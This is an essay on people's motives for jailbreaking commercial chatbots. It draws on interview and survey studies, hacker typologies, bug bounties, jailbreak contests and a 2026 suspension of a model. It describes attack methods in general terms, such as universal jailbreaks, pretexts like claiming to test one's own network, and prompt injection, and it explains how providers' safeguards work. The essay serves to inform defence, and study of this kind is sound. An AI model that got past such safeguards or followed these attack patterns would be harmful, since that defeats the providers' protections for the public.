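# Why people jailbreak commercial language models: curiosity, ideology and profit, and what each motive means for defence

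## What jailbreaking is and how attackers are sorted by motive

Providers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer chatbots to the public and set rules about what the chatbots may produce. For example, a chatbot will normally refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Providers enforce these rules with safeguards: they train the model to refuse, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to produce what these safeguards should have prevented. People jailbreak for different reasons, and a defence that works against one motive may not work against another. A reward for reporting flaws may win over a hobbyist but will do little to stop someone who sells access to jailbroken models for a living.

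The term "jailbreaking" comes from mobile phones. Early iPhone owners jailbroke their devices to change the background picture or install pirated software, which took specialised knowledge. Language models lowered that barrier because attackers could write in ordinary sentences. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of 28 people who attack such models, describes how screenshots of jailbreaks spread on Twitter and Reddit after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It also cites an experiment with 92 participants in which people without computing training managed to jailbreak models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry consortium's test method, notes that jailbreaks apply to a broad range of deployed systems because they need no conventional software flaw.

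Whether an output counts as a jailbreak depends on what the safeguards were for, and people disagree about that. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker announced a jailbreak of it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company said it was not a real one. Anthropic also doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, because the company publishes those instructions itself. Anyone assessing a reported jailbreak should therefore first ask which rule the output broke.

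### Related problems

Jailbreaking is most often confused with prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read on another person's behalf, such as a web page or an email. The user is the victim of a prompt injection but the attacker in a jailbreak. Even specialists treat the two as the same. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, which presents a scoring system for jailbreak methods, introduces jailbreaks as "also known as prompt injections". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports resistance to each separately. This is the better practice for a study of motive, because someone who plants an injection typically wants the user's data or money, whereas a jailbreaker wants something from the model.

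A thief who logs in with another customer's password gains access to the model but meets the same refusals as the customer did. A jailbreaker can still use a stolen account to avoid a ban, which will fall on the account's owner. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and train or edit the refusals away, after which the model needs no jailbreaking and no provider can block its output.

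### Safeguards, and what they reveal about motive

The first layer of defence is refusal training, in which the provider shows the model thousands of requests that it should turn down so that it learns to recognise similar ones. The Indian Express describes the method as only partly effective. At this layer, the model has only the conversation to go on, and anyone can type a legitimate reason for asking. Researchers at the security firm LayerX found in 2026 that Claude would attack a computer network after they said they were testing the network's defences. According to the same article, a provider might hesitate to close this gap because doing so would hinder companies that test their own networks as well as malicious hackers.

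Filters, which providers often call classifiers, are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. They too judge content, so a hobbyist and a thief who send the same words should get the same result, however strict the filter is. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to sort requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and adds a "safety margin", so that a request must look very clearly safe to pass. A wider margin catches more misuse but also blocks more honest work, and providers keep adjusting it. In early testing of Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version, and it rates the safeguards as equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

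Account monitoring gives the provider its only real evidence about the person, because it covers conduct over time. Staff can look at which subjects an account returns to, how it behaves after a refusal, and whether its requests form parts of a larger operation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stricter limits for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, and monitoring that takes in more context for those users. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic discovered through monitoring that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. The newspaper also reports that experts have doubts, because the volume of activity is enormous and companies are wary of barring legitimate customers. Conduct also doesn't prove motive, since a researcher who tests a model's limits every night for a month may leave much the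 same trail as a criminal doing so.

Some providers consider a user's identity and authorisation instead of their motive, since they can check an employer or a contract but have no comparable way to check a motive. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes legitimate from harmful security work by who is doing it and under what authorisation. Organisations can apply to its verification programmes for a version of the model with looser restrictions.

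### How hard leading models are to jailbreak

How hard a model is to jailbreak in 2026 depends heavily on the model. In July, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models to look for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as single methods that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated search found one for xAI's Grok 4.5 for about $58 and one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $278. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one in either of the two stronger models with the same search would probably cost more than $14,000.

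Those figures somewhat overstate how well the stronger models resist jailbreaks, because the test left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes how the US government restricted Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June over a cybersecurity jailbreak, which Anthropic then addressed. Defences have since improved. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best-defended models now refuse most casual attempts, but skilled and patient attackers still sometimes succeed.

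### Motive, goal, skill and resources

The words "casual", "skilled" and "patient" describe three different things about an attacker, and it helps to keep them separate. Motive is the reason a person jailbreaks a model, and the goal is the output or result they want. Skill is what they can do, and resources are the time, money and accounts they can use.

Suppose two people ask the same chatbot for a working exploit (a program that uses a security flaw to break in) for booking software that many clinics use. Both paste in the same jailbreak from a public forum. One wants to know whether it works on the newest model, and closes the window once it does. The other plans to lock the clinics' files and demand a ransom. They have the same immediate goal, and neither has shown any skill. They differ only in motive, which affects what each is likely to do next. If the model refuses, the hobbyist might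 try harder for fun, while the extortionist, who has no attachment to this model, may go to a weaker one.

Attackers' skill includes expertise in hacking and expertise in handling language models. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity scores the two separately, because a finding can rate high on one and low on the other. An experienced network intruder, for example, may be clumsy with a chatbot. The FAR.AI tests show how much expertise with language models can help. Randomly combining known techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 in 1,000 attempts, whereas Timm and colleagues got 385 from 500 attempts once experts chose the combinations.

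Technical classifications usually stop at this point. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and Inie and colleagues note that it is based more on tangible outcomes than on psychology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has released a common method for measuring how severe a jailbreak is, which Kumari describes for general readers in *Explained*. An engineer deciding which vulnerability to fix first doesn't need to know the attacker's motive. Motive matters more when deciding whether a ban, a bounty or a change of rules would keep that person from coming back.

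### How computer security sorted hackers

Criminologists and psychologists faced a similar problem with computer intruders before chatbots existed. The word "hacker" describes an activity and hides the differences among the people who do it, as Rogers complained in *A New Hacker Taxonomy*. Rogers's later and fuller scheme, *The Development of a Meaningful Hacker Taxonomy* (2005), has eight groups. Novices hack for thrills and ego, and "cyber-punks" for media attention and sometimes money. Insiders, mostly disgruntled employees, want revenge. Petty thieves and professional criminals want money, and "information warriors" act out of patriotism. The "old guard" hack out of curiosity and for the intellectual challenge. Rogers included the eighth group, virus writers, mainly as a placeholder for further research.

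The scheme shows motive and skill separately by placing the groups on a circle. Groups with related motives are near each other around the circumference, and more skilled groups are farther from the centre. Political activists appear with question marks, as a possible ninth group, because Rogers thought their true motivation was too uncertain to discuss.

Rogers argued that treating all hackers alike was like studying crime by putting shoplifters and homicidal psychopaths in one category, and that better categories would help both researchers and police. Rogers did not match a defence to each group, which is the harder task that a model provider faces.

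The people who built these typologies admitted that the evidence was thin. Many earlier studies had relied on the popular media, loose surveys and personal observation. Loper (2000), in *The Criminology of Computer Hackers*, a dissertation that built its own typology on the theory of subcultures, found no agreed definition of a hacker and no published direct observation of hackers at work. Existing statistical research had used stand-ins for hackers. A later thesis from the University of Alabama, *Exploiting the digital frontier*, merged four older schemes into five types and set out to test which motives, including curiosity, money, ideology and revenge, went with which type. Researchers sorted hackers into types first and were slow to test the results, which is a reason for caution about any similar scheme for jailbreakers.

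Rogers observed that old guard hackers wrote attack programs they rarely used and posted them where less skilled people picked them up. Jailbreaks spread in the same way, although some people keep theirs secret so that providers will not close the loophole. A fraudster can end up using a method that somebody else devised for amusement, and the provider cannot tell from its wording which of them is using it.

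### Three attacker classes

An attacker class groups people by why they jailbreak, regardless of method. Three classes cover much of what providers deal with. Challenge-seekers jailbreak mainly out of curiosity, for fun or to test their skill, and they resemble Rogers's old guard and some of his novices. Objectors reject the provider's content rules or need forbidden output for a cause. They include both a novelist who finds the rules prudish and an extremist who wants propaganda, so membership in this class is a poor guide to how dangerous a person is. Buyers and resellers, the third class, buy and sell unrestricted access.

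The label "profit" would combine two groups in this last class, resellers and buyers, who have different interests. Some resellers run wrapper services, which are paid sites or bots that pass requests to another company's model with a jailbreak added. They need the jailbreak to keep working and customers to keep paying, but they may not care what the model writes. Buyers may want anything from help with fraud to erotica, and a buyer of erotica may have more in common with the novelist than with the fraudster who uses the same service. A provider that finds evidence of payment therefore learns a good deal about the seller but very little about the customer's purpose.

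Some attackers don't fit these categories neatly. A criminal who devises a jailbreak for their own use neither buys nor sells access, but is still motivated by money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists people who stand to gain financially from cyberattacks among the adversaries Anthropic expects to attack its safeguards. State-sponsored hackers work under orders and are closest to Rogers's information warriors. Professional red teamers are paid to attack a system and find its weaknesses so that someone can fix them, and they may enjoy the puzzle as much as any hobbyist.

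## People who jailbreak for curiosity and challenge

Challenge-seekers are the easiest attackers to study because many of them publish and willingly explain what they do. An early example is Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington in 2023. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes how he treated ChatGPT's refusals as puzzles. Albert said getting past one was like a video game, "like you just unlocked that next level".

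Albert founded Jailbreak Chat, a website that gathered jailbreaks from Reddit and other forums. Visitors could add their own, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Researchers soon took data from the site, and one team sorted 78 of its prompts into ten categories. Jenna Burrell, then research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that people like Albert belonged to a tradition going back to the "phone phreaks" of the 1950s, who learned to manipulate telephone systems. Burrell thought the behaviour was mostly playful but that others could use the same methods less playfully.

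### An interview study of early jailbreakers

The fullest account of why people do this is the study by Inie, Stray and Derczynski. They held 28 interviews by video call in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They first approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, software engineers, a game designer, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to talk.

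The interviewers asked participants what they called the activity, why they did it and how they judged the results. They also invited them to share their screens and attack a model live. The team analysed the recordings using grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from the interviews rather than start with a hypothesis. Two of the team read three transcripts together and attached short labels to passages of interest. They then invited one of those three interviewees to become a co-author, apparently Stray, whom the acknowledgements list among the participants. The two researchers and their new co-author divided ten more interviews among themselves and labelled another two together, and Inie labelled the remaining 13 alone. The team grouped the resulting 265 labels, which covered more than 2,000 passages, into 16 categories and developed a theory from them.

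Bringing in a participant gave the team inside knowledge, but also meant that one of the people under study helped interpret the others. Of the 28 interviews, 23 were labelled by only one researcher, though the three researchers discussed and aligned their labels before Inie started on the last 13.

Inie and colleagues mostly avoid exact counts because they doubt that anyone can meaningfully count how many people "felt" something. In their paper, "most" means more than 14 of the 28 participants, "many" or "several" means seven to 13, and "some" means four to six. These words have the same meanings in the account of motives below.

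### Fun, curiosity, concern and credit

The study distinguishes intrinsic motivation, which is doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, from extrinsic motivation, which is doing it for something else, such as a reward. Most participants were mainly intrinsically motivated and attacked models in their own time.

Most did it simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Part of the enjoyment came from surprise. A participant who failed to get a fight scene between two fictional characters asked instead for a story in which they discussed their feelings in the woods, and found the result funnier than the fight would have been. Another would get curious about whether a model would do a certain thing, then spend an unplanned hour or two in a "trance state" of trial and error.

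Many participants also worried about harm. They mentioned misinformation, automated hacking and how easy it is to attack any system that takes instructions in ordinary language. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control. Several doubted that offensive language, which attracted much of the press coverage, was the most serious problem.

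Inie and colleagues count concern as an intrinsic motive, which fits awkwardly with their own definition, since someone who jailbreaks a model to prevent harm is doing it for the result. The distinction matters in practice because a person worried about a flaw may well be satisfied when the provider fixes it, while a person jailbreaking for fun may treat the fix as a new challenge.

The extrinsic motives were professional and social. Some participants already worked on red teams or as researchers, and others hoped to. "I want somebody to hire me to do this," one said. When asked about other outside rewards, many mentioned credit for adding something useful to the discussion, or the attention their posts received. One said that about 100,000 people had seen a harmless post in which ChatGPT rewrote a pop song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. Other people get the same kind of attention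 by posting dangerous outputs.

Participants' goals varied more than their motives. Some played games with a fixed objective, such as getting the model to give a recipe for methamphetamine, describe ways to evade tax or explain how to raise the dead. One set these as challenges for friends and family. Organisers choose the target in a contest such as HackAPrompt, but these players chose their own. The mix of dangerous and absurd requests suggests that they picked targets mainly because the model would refuse them.

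### What the study leaves out

Participants had no agreed name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming and only two called it jailbreaking. The researchers settled on "red teaming" and defined it by five characteristics: it tests limits, has no malicious intent, is done by hand, depends on a community and requires an "alchemist mindset", which means mixing things together without fully understanding why they work.

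The second characteristic limits what can be concluded from the study. If a fraudster had described using a jailbreak to write scam messages, the definition would have excluded it, so the study cannot show that most jailbreakers are harmless or estimate what share are. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to crimes. They reply that they were studying the open sharing of jailbreaks, and that red teaming by its nature only imitates a real attack. This is a fair answer to their own research question, but a provider also has to deal with people who keep their jailbreaks private.

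The term "red teaming" is also open to question. Inie and colleagues note a consensus that red teaming needs a definite target, yet much of the play they describe was open-ended. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) drew on 26 interviews and attended three public red-teaming events. They found that practitioners who had done red teaming in other fields often objected to using the term for prompting a chatbot, because it ignored lessons those fields had learned. A user who tells a provider "I was only red teaming" may mean a contracted test or prompting for fun.

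The study is also limited by its recruitment, because the researchers looked for people who already posted in public. They argue that this population was small and that later interviews added little to the categories. One participant put the core group at about a dozen people on Twitter. However, the lack of new answers shows only that more interviews with similar people would probably have produced the same ones. The researchers also stress that they wanted to map the range of motives rather than measure how common each was, so the study is useful for its list of motives but not for their proportions.

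The interviews also took place before a market in paid jailbroken access had developed, so resellers were unlikely to appear in the sample. Inie and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in January 2025, two years after the last interview, and call it a snapshot. They argue that later research supports their categories, but the research they cite classifies jailbreaking techniques, so it supports their findings about how people jailbreak and has little bearing on their findings about motives.

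### Ordinary users who try to get round a refusal

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a British survey that gives a better idea of how common playful motives are among people who aren't experts. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened a representative sample of 3,270 adults and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. They expected that people might jailbreak a chatbot without thinking of it as jailbreaking, so they asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if it had, whether the person had tried to get the output anyway.

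Of the 351 people who had met a refusal, 231 (about two thirds) had tried to get round it. They made up about a quarter of all the regular users in the survey. Their reasons included exploring the chatbot's capabilities and limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and finding specific information (120), and just over a hundred people gave more than one reason. Fun and curiosity were common motives among ordinary users as well, but about half of those who tried wanted the information, a motive that rarely comes up in the interviews with experts.

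The survey question was broad enough to include people whom few providers would regard as attackers. One respondent was writing a book and could not get the chatbot to describe a gory scene. Another said that the chatbot had misunderstood an acceptable request. The survey also relied on people's own accounts, and none of its three reasons was embarrassing to choose, so someone who wanted information for a harmful purpose could have ticked "specific information".

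In Grosse and Ebert's sample, women made up 26% of the people who had tried to get round a refusal, compared with 42% of all participants. Inie and colleagues had suggested that the shortage of women in their study might reflect less interest among women in tinkering with technology. But when Grosse and Ebert considered several characteristics together, neither gender, age nor familiarity with technology reliably predicted who would try. A provider would learn little about motive from a user's demographic profile.

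Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of these cases better than "jailbreaking" does. That may be right about people's intentions, but they add that exploring can still cause harm. An employee acting only out of curiosity could extract payroll records from a company chatbot that has access to them.

Some playful users care a lot about the output. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) examined how young people use Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Some enjoyed acting out murders and other transgressions, and one complained that villains would suddenly develop morals and refuse to kill anyone. The paper interprets such play as a way to exercise control and explore taboo subjects with little at stake, though it does not claim that all of it is harmless. The study was not about jailbreaking, but its examples show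 that a refusal a puzzle-lover would enjoy can annoy someone who wants to continue a story. Suitable rules for fiction might remove any reason that person has to jailbreak, whereas the puzzle-lover would look for another refusal to get around.

### When the hobby becomes work

Since the first interviews, attacking models has become an established research field. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attacks for testing models, 15 of them PhD students. Several interviewees had become interested after seeing what ordinary users did with chatbots. One had seen Reddit users share chats in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another had found an online community discussing how to "tame" a social chatbot and collected the posts as research data.

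Other participants wanted to fill technical gaps or test whether models met the requirements of the European Union's AI Act, and some cared most about fixing the flaws they found. Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search for failures among an enormous number of possible prompts, and they valued attacks that covered a wide range of them. One disliked work that consisted of rewriting prompts because it seemed to contribute little technically, whereas the hobbyists of 2022 had spent whole evenings doing this for pleasure. Only three of the 16 people the researchers invited from industry took part, so the study represents academic red teamers better than those inside companies.

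Valen Tagliabue, whom the Guardian profiled in 2026, has a background in psychology and is paid to jailbreak models. Tagliabue was also lead author on *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which combines verbal and behavioural tests of AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account. By Inie and colleagues' definition, a paid jailbreaker is extrinsically motivated, but such a person may also be curious or concerned about safety.

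The Guardian portrait also describes the emotional strain of the work, and other evidence suggests the problem is wider. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) collect reports of red teamers who suffered guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. They argue that the role itself contributes to the harm, because a red teamer has to play someone who wants disturbing material and help produce it, whereas a content moderator looks at what others have made. They cite an experiment in which participants who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, although they knew the character was not real. The reaction was weaker when the character communicated only in text, as a chatbot usually does.

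Pendse and colleagues argue largely from comparisons with other occupations, such as acting and conflict photography, and do not estimate how many red teamers are affected. They also mention that red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Even so, a provider that hires challenge-seekers should not assume they will still enjoy the work when they have to do it every day on subjects someone else has chosen. Companies also often encourage or require red teamers to keep their findings confidential, which takes away the public credit that many early jailbreakers valued.

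### What a defender can expect

A provider should expect challenge-seekers to start work as soon as it releases a model. Inie and colleagues observed that people publicly exposed failures within hours of each major company's release in the period they studied. They mention this as background and give no timings, but the jailbreak that a hacker announced shortly after the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 fits the pattern. People probably act quickly because a new model offers a fresh puzzle and a chance to be first, though this is inferred from the motives they reported. Updates may have a similar effect, since participants saw methods stop working from week to week and remained confident of finding others. It makes sense for a provider to have staff ready to assess reports and adjust filters in the first days after a release, when many of these people will be trying to jailbreak the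 model.

Public sharing is also well documented. The interview study was bound to find it because it recruited people who shared, but Jailbreak Chat is separate evidence that the habit extended beyond the interviewees. Only one participant recalled any criticism within the community for publishing, and only on a single occasion. Professional red teamers also relied on Twitter to build up their tools. Providers can learn about many jailbreaks with little effort by reading the same forums, but so can anyone who wants to misuse them. A lack of forum posts is weak evidence that a model is secure, because some people keep what they find to themselves. Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether respondents had shared their attempts, so their survey does not show how many casual jailbreakers ever publish anything.

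The evidence on effort is older and less secure. Apart from the professionals, most of the interviewees estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they meant to write about it. They were estimating from memory, and the models they attacked had much weaker safeguards. By February 2025, a prototype set of filters had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An afternoon is unlikely to be enough against a system like that. Some hobbyists will presumably give up, while others will pool their efforts or automate the search, but none of these studies followed people to find out. Participants described their sessions as bursts of small variations on one request, so a provider might expect to see the same pattern in a challenge-seeker's account,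 but the researchers did not examine account records.

The weakest of the four expectations is that challenge-seekers have little interest in using the output. It fits the people who asked how to raise the dead, and Inie and colleagues report that hobbyists often just wanted the model to obey. But other participants wanted material for posts or art. Albert used jailbreaks to get imitations of Ernest Hemingway and thought them closer to Hemingway's style than ChatGPT's ordinary attempts. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used one to get a basketball prediction. It is safer to assume that most challenge-seekers do not intend to act on any dangerous output they extract. Even this assumption relies on self-reports, and it offers no protection once they have posted the output or the method. Providers should therefore judge a jailbreak's seriousness by what it makes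 possible, even when the person who found it was clearly playing.

Deciding how to treat the person is harder, and OpenAI's early position was ambivalent. In 2023 a spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but would warn, suspend or ban users who kept submitting prompts that broke its policies. A hobbyist testing those limits could easily break the policies repeatedly. Around the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme or a network of red teamers. Either would give people like Albert a permitted way to continue.

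## Contests, bounties and reporting channels for people who find jailbreaks

OpenAI opened a bug bounty for ordinary security flaws in April 2023. By March 2026 it had rewarded 409 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That month it added a second public programme for safety problems, such as an AI agent that leaks its user's data. Neither programme normally rewards jailbreaks, but OpenAI (2026) invited people who find them to apply for private campaigns on particular kinds of harm.

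A provider that wants people to report the jailbreaks they find has to decide what it will accept, whom it will protect from bans and lawsuits, and who may send reports. It also has to grade the reports, pay for them, fix the flaws and decide what the finder may publish afterwards.

### Choices in running a programme

If a provider accepted a report of every broken rule, trivial reports would overwhelm its staff. OpenAI turns away jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is much narrower and pays only for universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats. The company tests them on a set of questions that it shares with accepted participants. Someone who finds a serious jailbreak on another subject has to use a different channel.

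Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, reject this reason in an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, pointing out that some methods let a provider block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's record suggests the time needed varies a lot. In June 2026 it trained a filter against one reported technique in less than three weeks, but a year passed between its first paper on classifiers and the redesign that fixed their main weaknesses. Even a slow repair can't start until somebody reports the flaw, so Google's reason is a poor argument for refusing reports.

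Anyone who tests a model for dangerous outputs breaks the provider's usage policy and risks a ban or worse. Security programmes usually address this with a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow published rules. The provider can extend the promise to everyone or only to people it has already accepted. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a separate version of its latest model for authorised testing, which protects them and makes staff less likely to mistake their tests for misuse.

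People outside such programmes have less legal protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing safe harbours may not cover jailbreaking, because companies often exclude it from their standard security channels. Anthropic's entry for its former disclosure programme on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, lists a general safe harbour but leaves the AI research field blank. A cautious researcher would want protection for AI research in writing, although the blank field does not mean Anthropic refused it.

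Programs can be open to anyone or require an application. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to its first large test of classifiers, based on their availability, experience and ethical judgement. Vetting makes sense when participants will handle questions about weapons. However, a rejected applicant may still have a working jailbreak, and an open channel would at least let them report it to the provider.

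A provider that grades jailbreak reports must decide whether to publish its criteria. Anthropic grades biological jailbreaks against an internal rubric and makes the final decision itself. One reason to keep a rubric private is to stop people from optimizing for the score. Participants in Anthropic's first test did so anyway, although they learned only which of their answers had passed. Many of the highest-scoring reports relied on very long answers or harmless-sounding versions of the questions, and Anthropic thought these were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. Keeping the rubric private therefore gave little protection against gaming, and it left participants unable to check their scores.

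Bounty programmes can pay the first person to succeed or everyone who finds something new. In its biological bounty, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that answered every question using several jailbreaks. A race suits challenge-seekers who like to be first, but it leaves the runner-up with a working jailbreak and at most a smaller, discretionary award. Anthropic instead pays for each novel universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale up to $35,000.

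Developers can fix a reported jailbreak by blocking the technique or by changing the design that let it through. Blocking is faster, but a small variation may get past the new filter. After attackers got past filters that checked questions and answers separately, Anthropic built one that checks each answer together with the question. Old flaws can also return in new models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested it against jailbreaks from earlier testing rounds.

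The last choice is what the finder may publish, and when. In conventional security work, the finder usually waits a few months for a fix and then describes the flaw publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) for their biological programmes. Anthropic's participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not describe a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed the flaw.

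### What contests and bounties have found

The largest early contest avoided dangerous outputs by using a harmless target. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which people from more than 50 countries tried to make a model abandon its assigned task, such as translation, and print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. A computer could check the results, and the organisers could publish the attacks. The contest was closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking, so its results are little evidence of how easily the same people could have extracted instructions for a weapon.

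Anthropic's two tests of its classifiers used more realistic targets. In the first, which was private, participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second, in February 2025, was a public challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the final results.

| Event | Participants | Effort | Paid | Result |
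|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | More than 2,800 | More than 600,000 prompts | $37,500 in prizes | Competitors solved nine of ten challenges |
| Anthropic's private test, reported January 2025 | 183 active, of 405 invited | About 4,720 hours | $95,000 | 113 reports, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | More than 300,000 chats | $55,000 | Four teams passed all levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

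Competitors solved nine of HackAPrompt's ten challenges within the first few days, although the organisers had thought them robust. No one solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis. Only 7.7% of about 560,000 practice prompts worked, which fits with hobbyists trying one small variation after another. The winners included the professional jailbreaker Valen Tagliabue.

In Anthropic's private test, the best reports fell well short of a universal jailbreak. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five. The estimate of 4,720 hours is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and relies partly on what participants said about their time. A larger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could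 have sold it. The reward also required only half the detail, so participants had little reason to push further.

The public challenge went differently. The Decoder (2025) reports that someone passed all eight levels within six days, after participants had together spent an estimated 3,700 hours. At that point Jan Leike of Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but by the end of the challenge one team had found one and another had come close. A provider that stopped such a contest after the first week would have wrongly concluded that participants could not find a universal jailbreak.

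Anthropic later used bounty results to measure progress between versions of its filters. Because some versions received more attention than others, it counted serious flaws per query. It defined a serious flaw as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 queries against the older design. Four of these got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. Against the filter that read questions and answers together, participants found two serious flaws in 226,000 queries. Only one got answers to all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find.

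A cheaper version of that filter had about the same rate of serious flaws, and no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak. But experts working outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. An unclaimed prize therefore shows that a system withstood the people who entered, but a better-equipped attacker may still get through. The same caution applies to Anthropic's newest version, in which testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours.

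OpenAI has published less about its results. It offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions in 2025, and the same sum for five questions in April 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July it made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. The announcement (OpenAI, 2026) does not give the number of participants or successful attacks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company raised the reward because nobody had won or because it wanted more people to try.

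### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners doing defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Willison (2026) used a script to detect when access ended and logged the time as 9:59 p.m.

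The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and at first Anthropic had only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

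Anthropic concluded that the researchers had got the model to do routine defensive work that its filters block only as a precaution. Others disputed that anyone had jailbroken the model. The news report *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* describes the view of Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, that defenders should be able to ask a model to find and fix bugs. She and more than 100 other security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to restore access. If a jailbreak is anything that gets past a safeguard, the Amazon method probably counts as a minor one, since Anthropic had set its filters to catch such requests. But most of the detail about the finding comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in calling it minor.

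Anthropic ended the dispute by fixing the flaw, though it still argued that the flaw was not serious. It worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and customers could use it again the next day.

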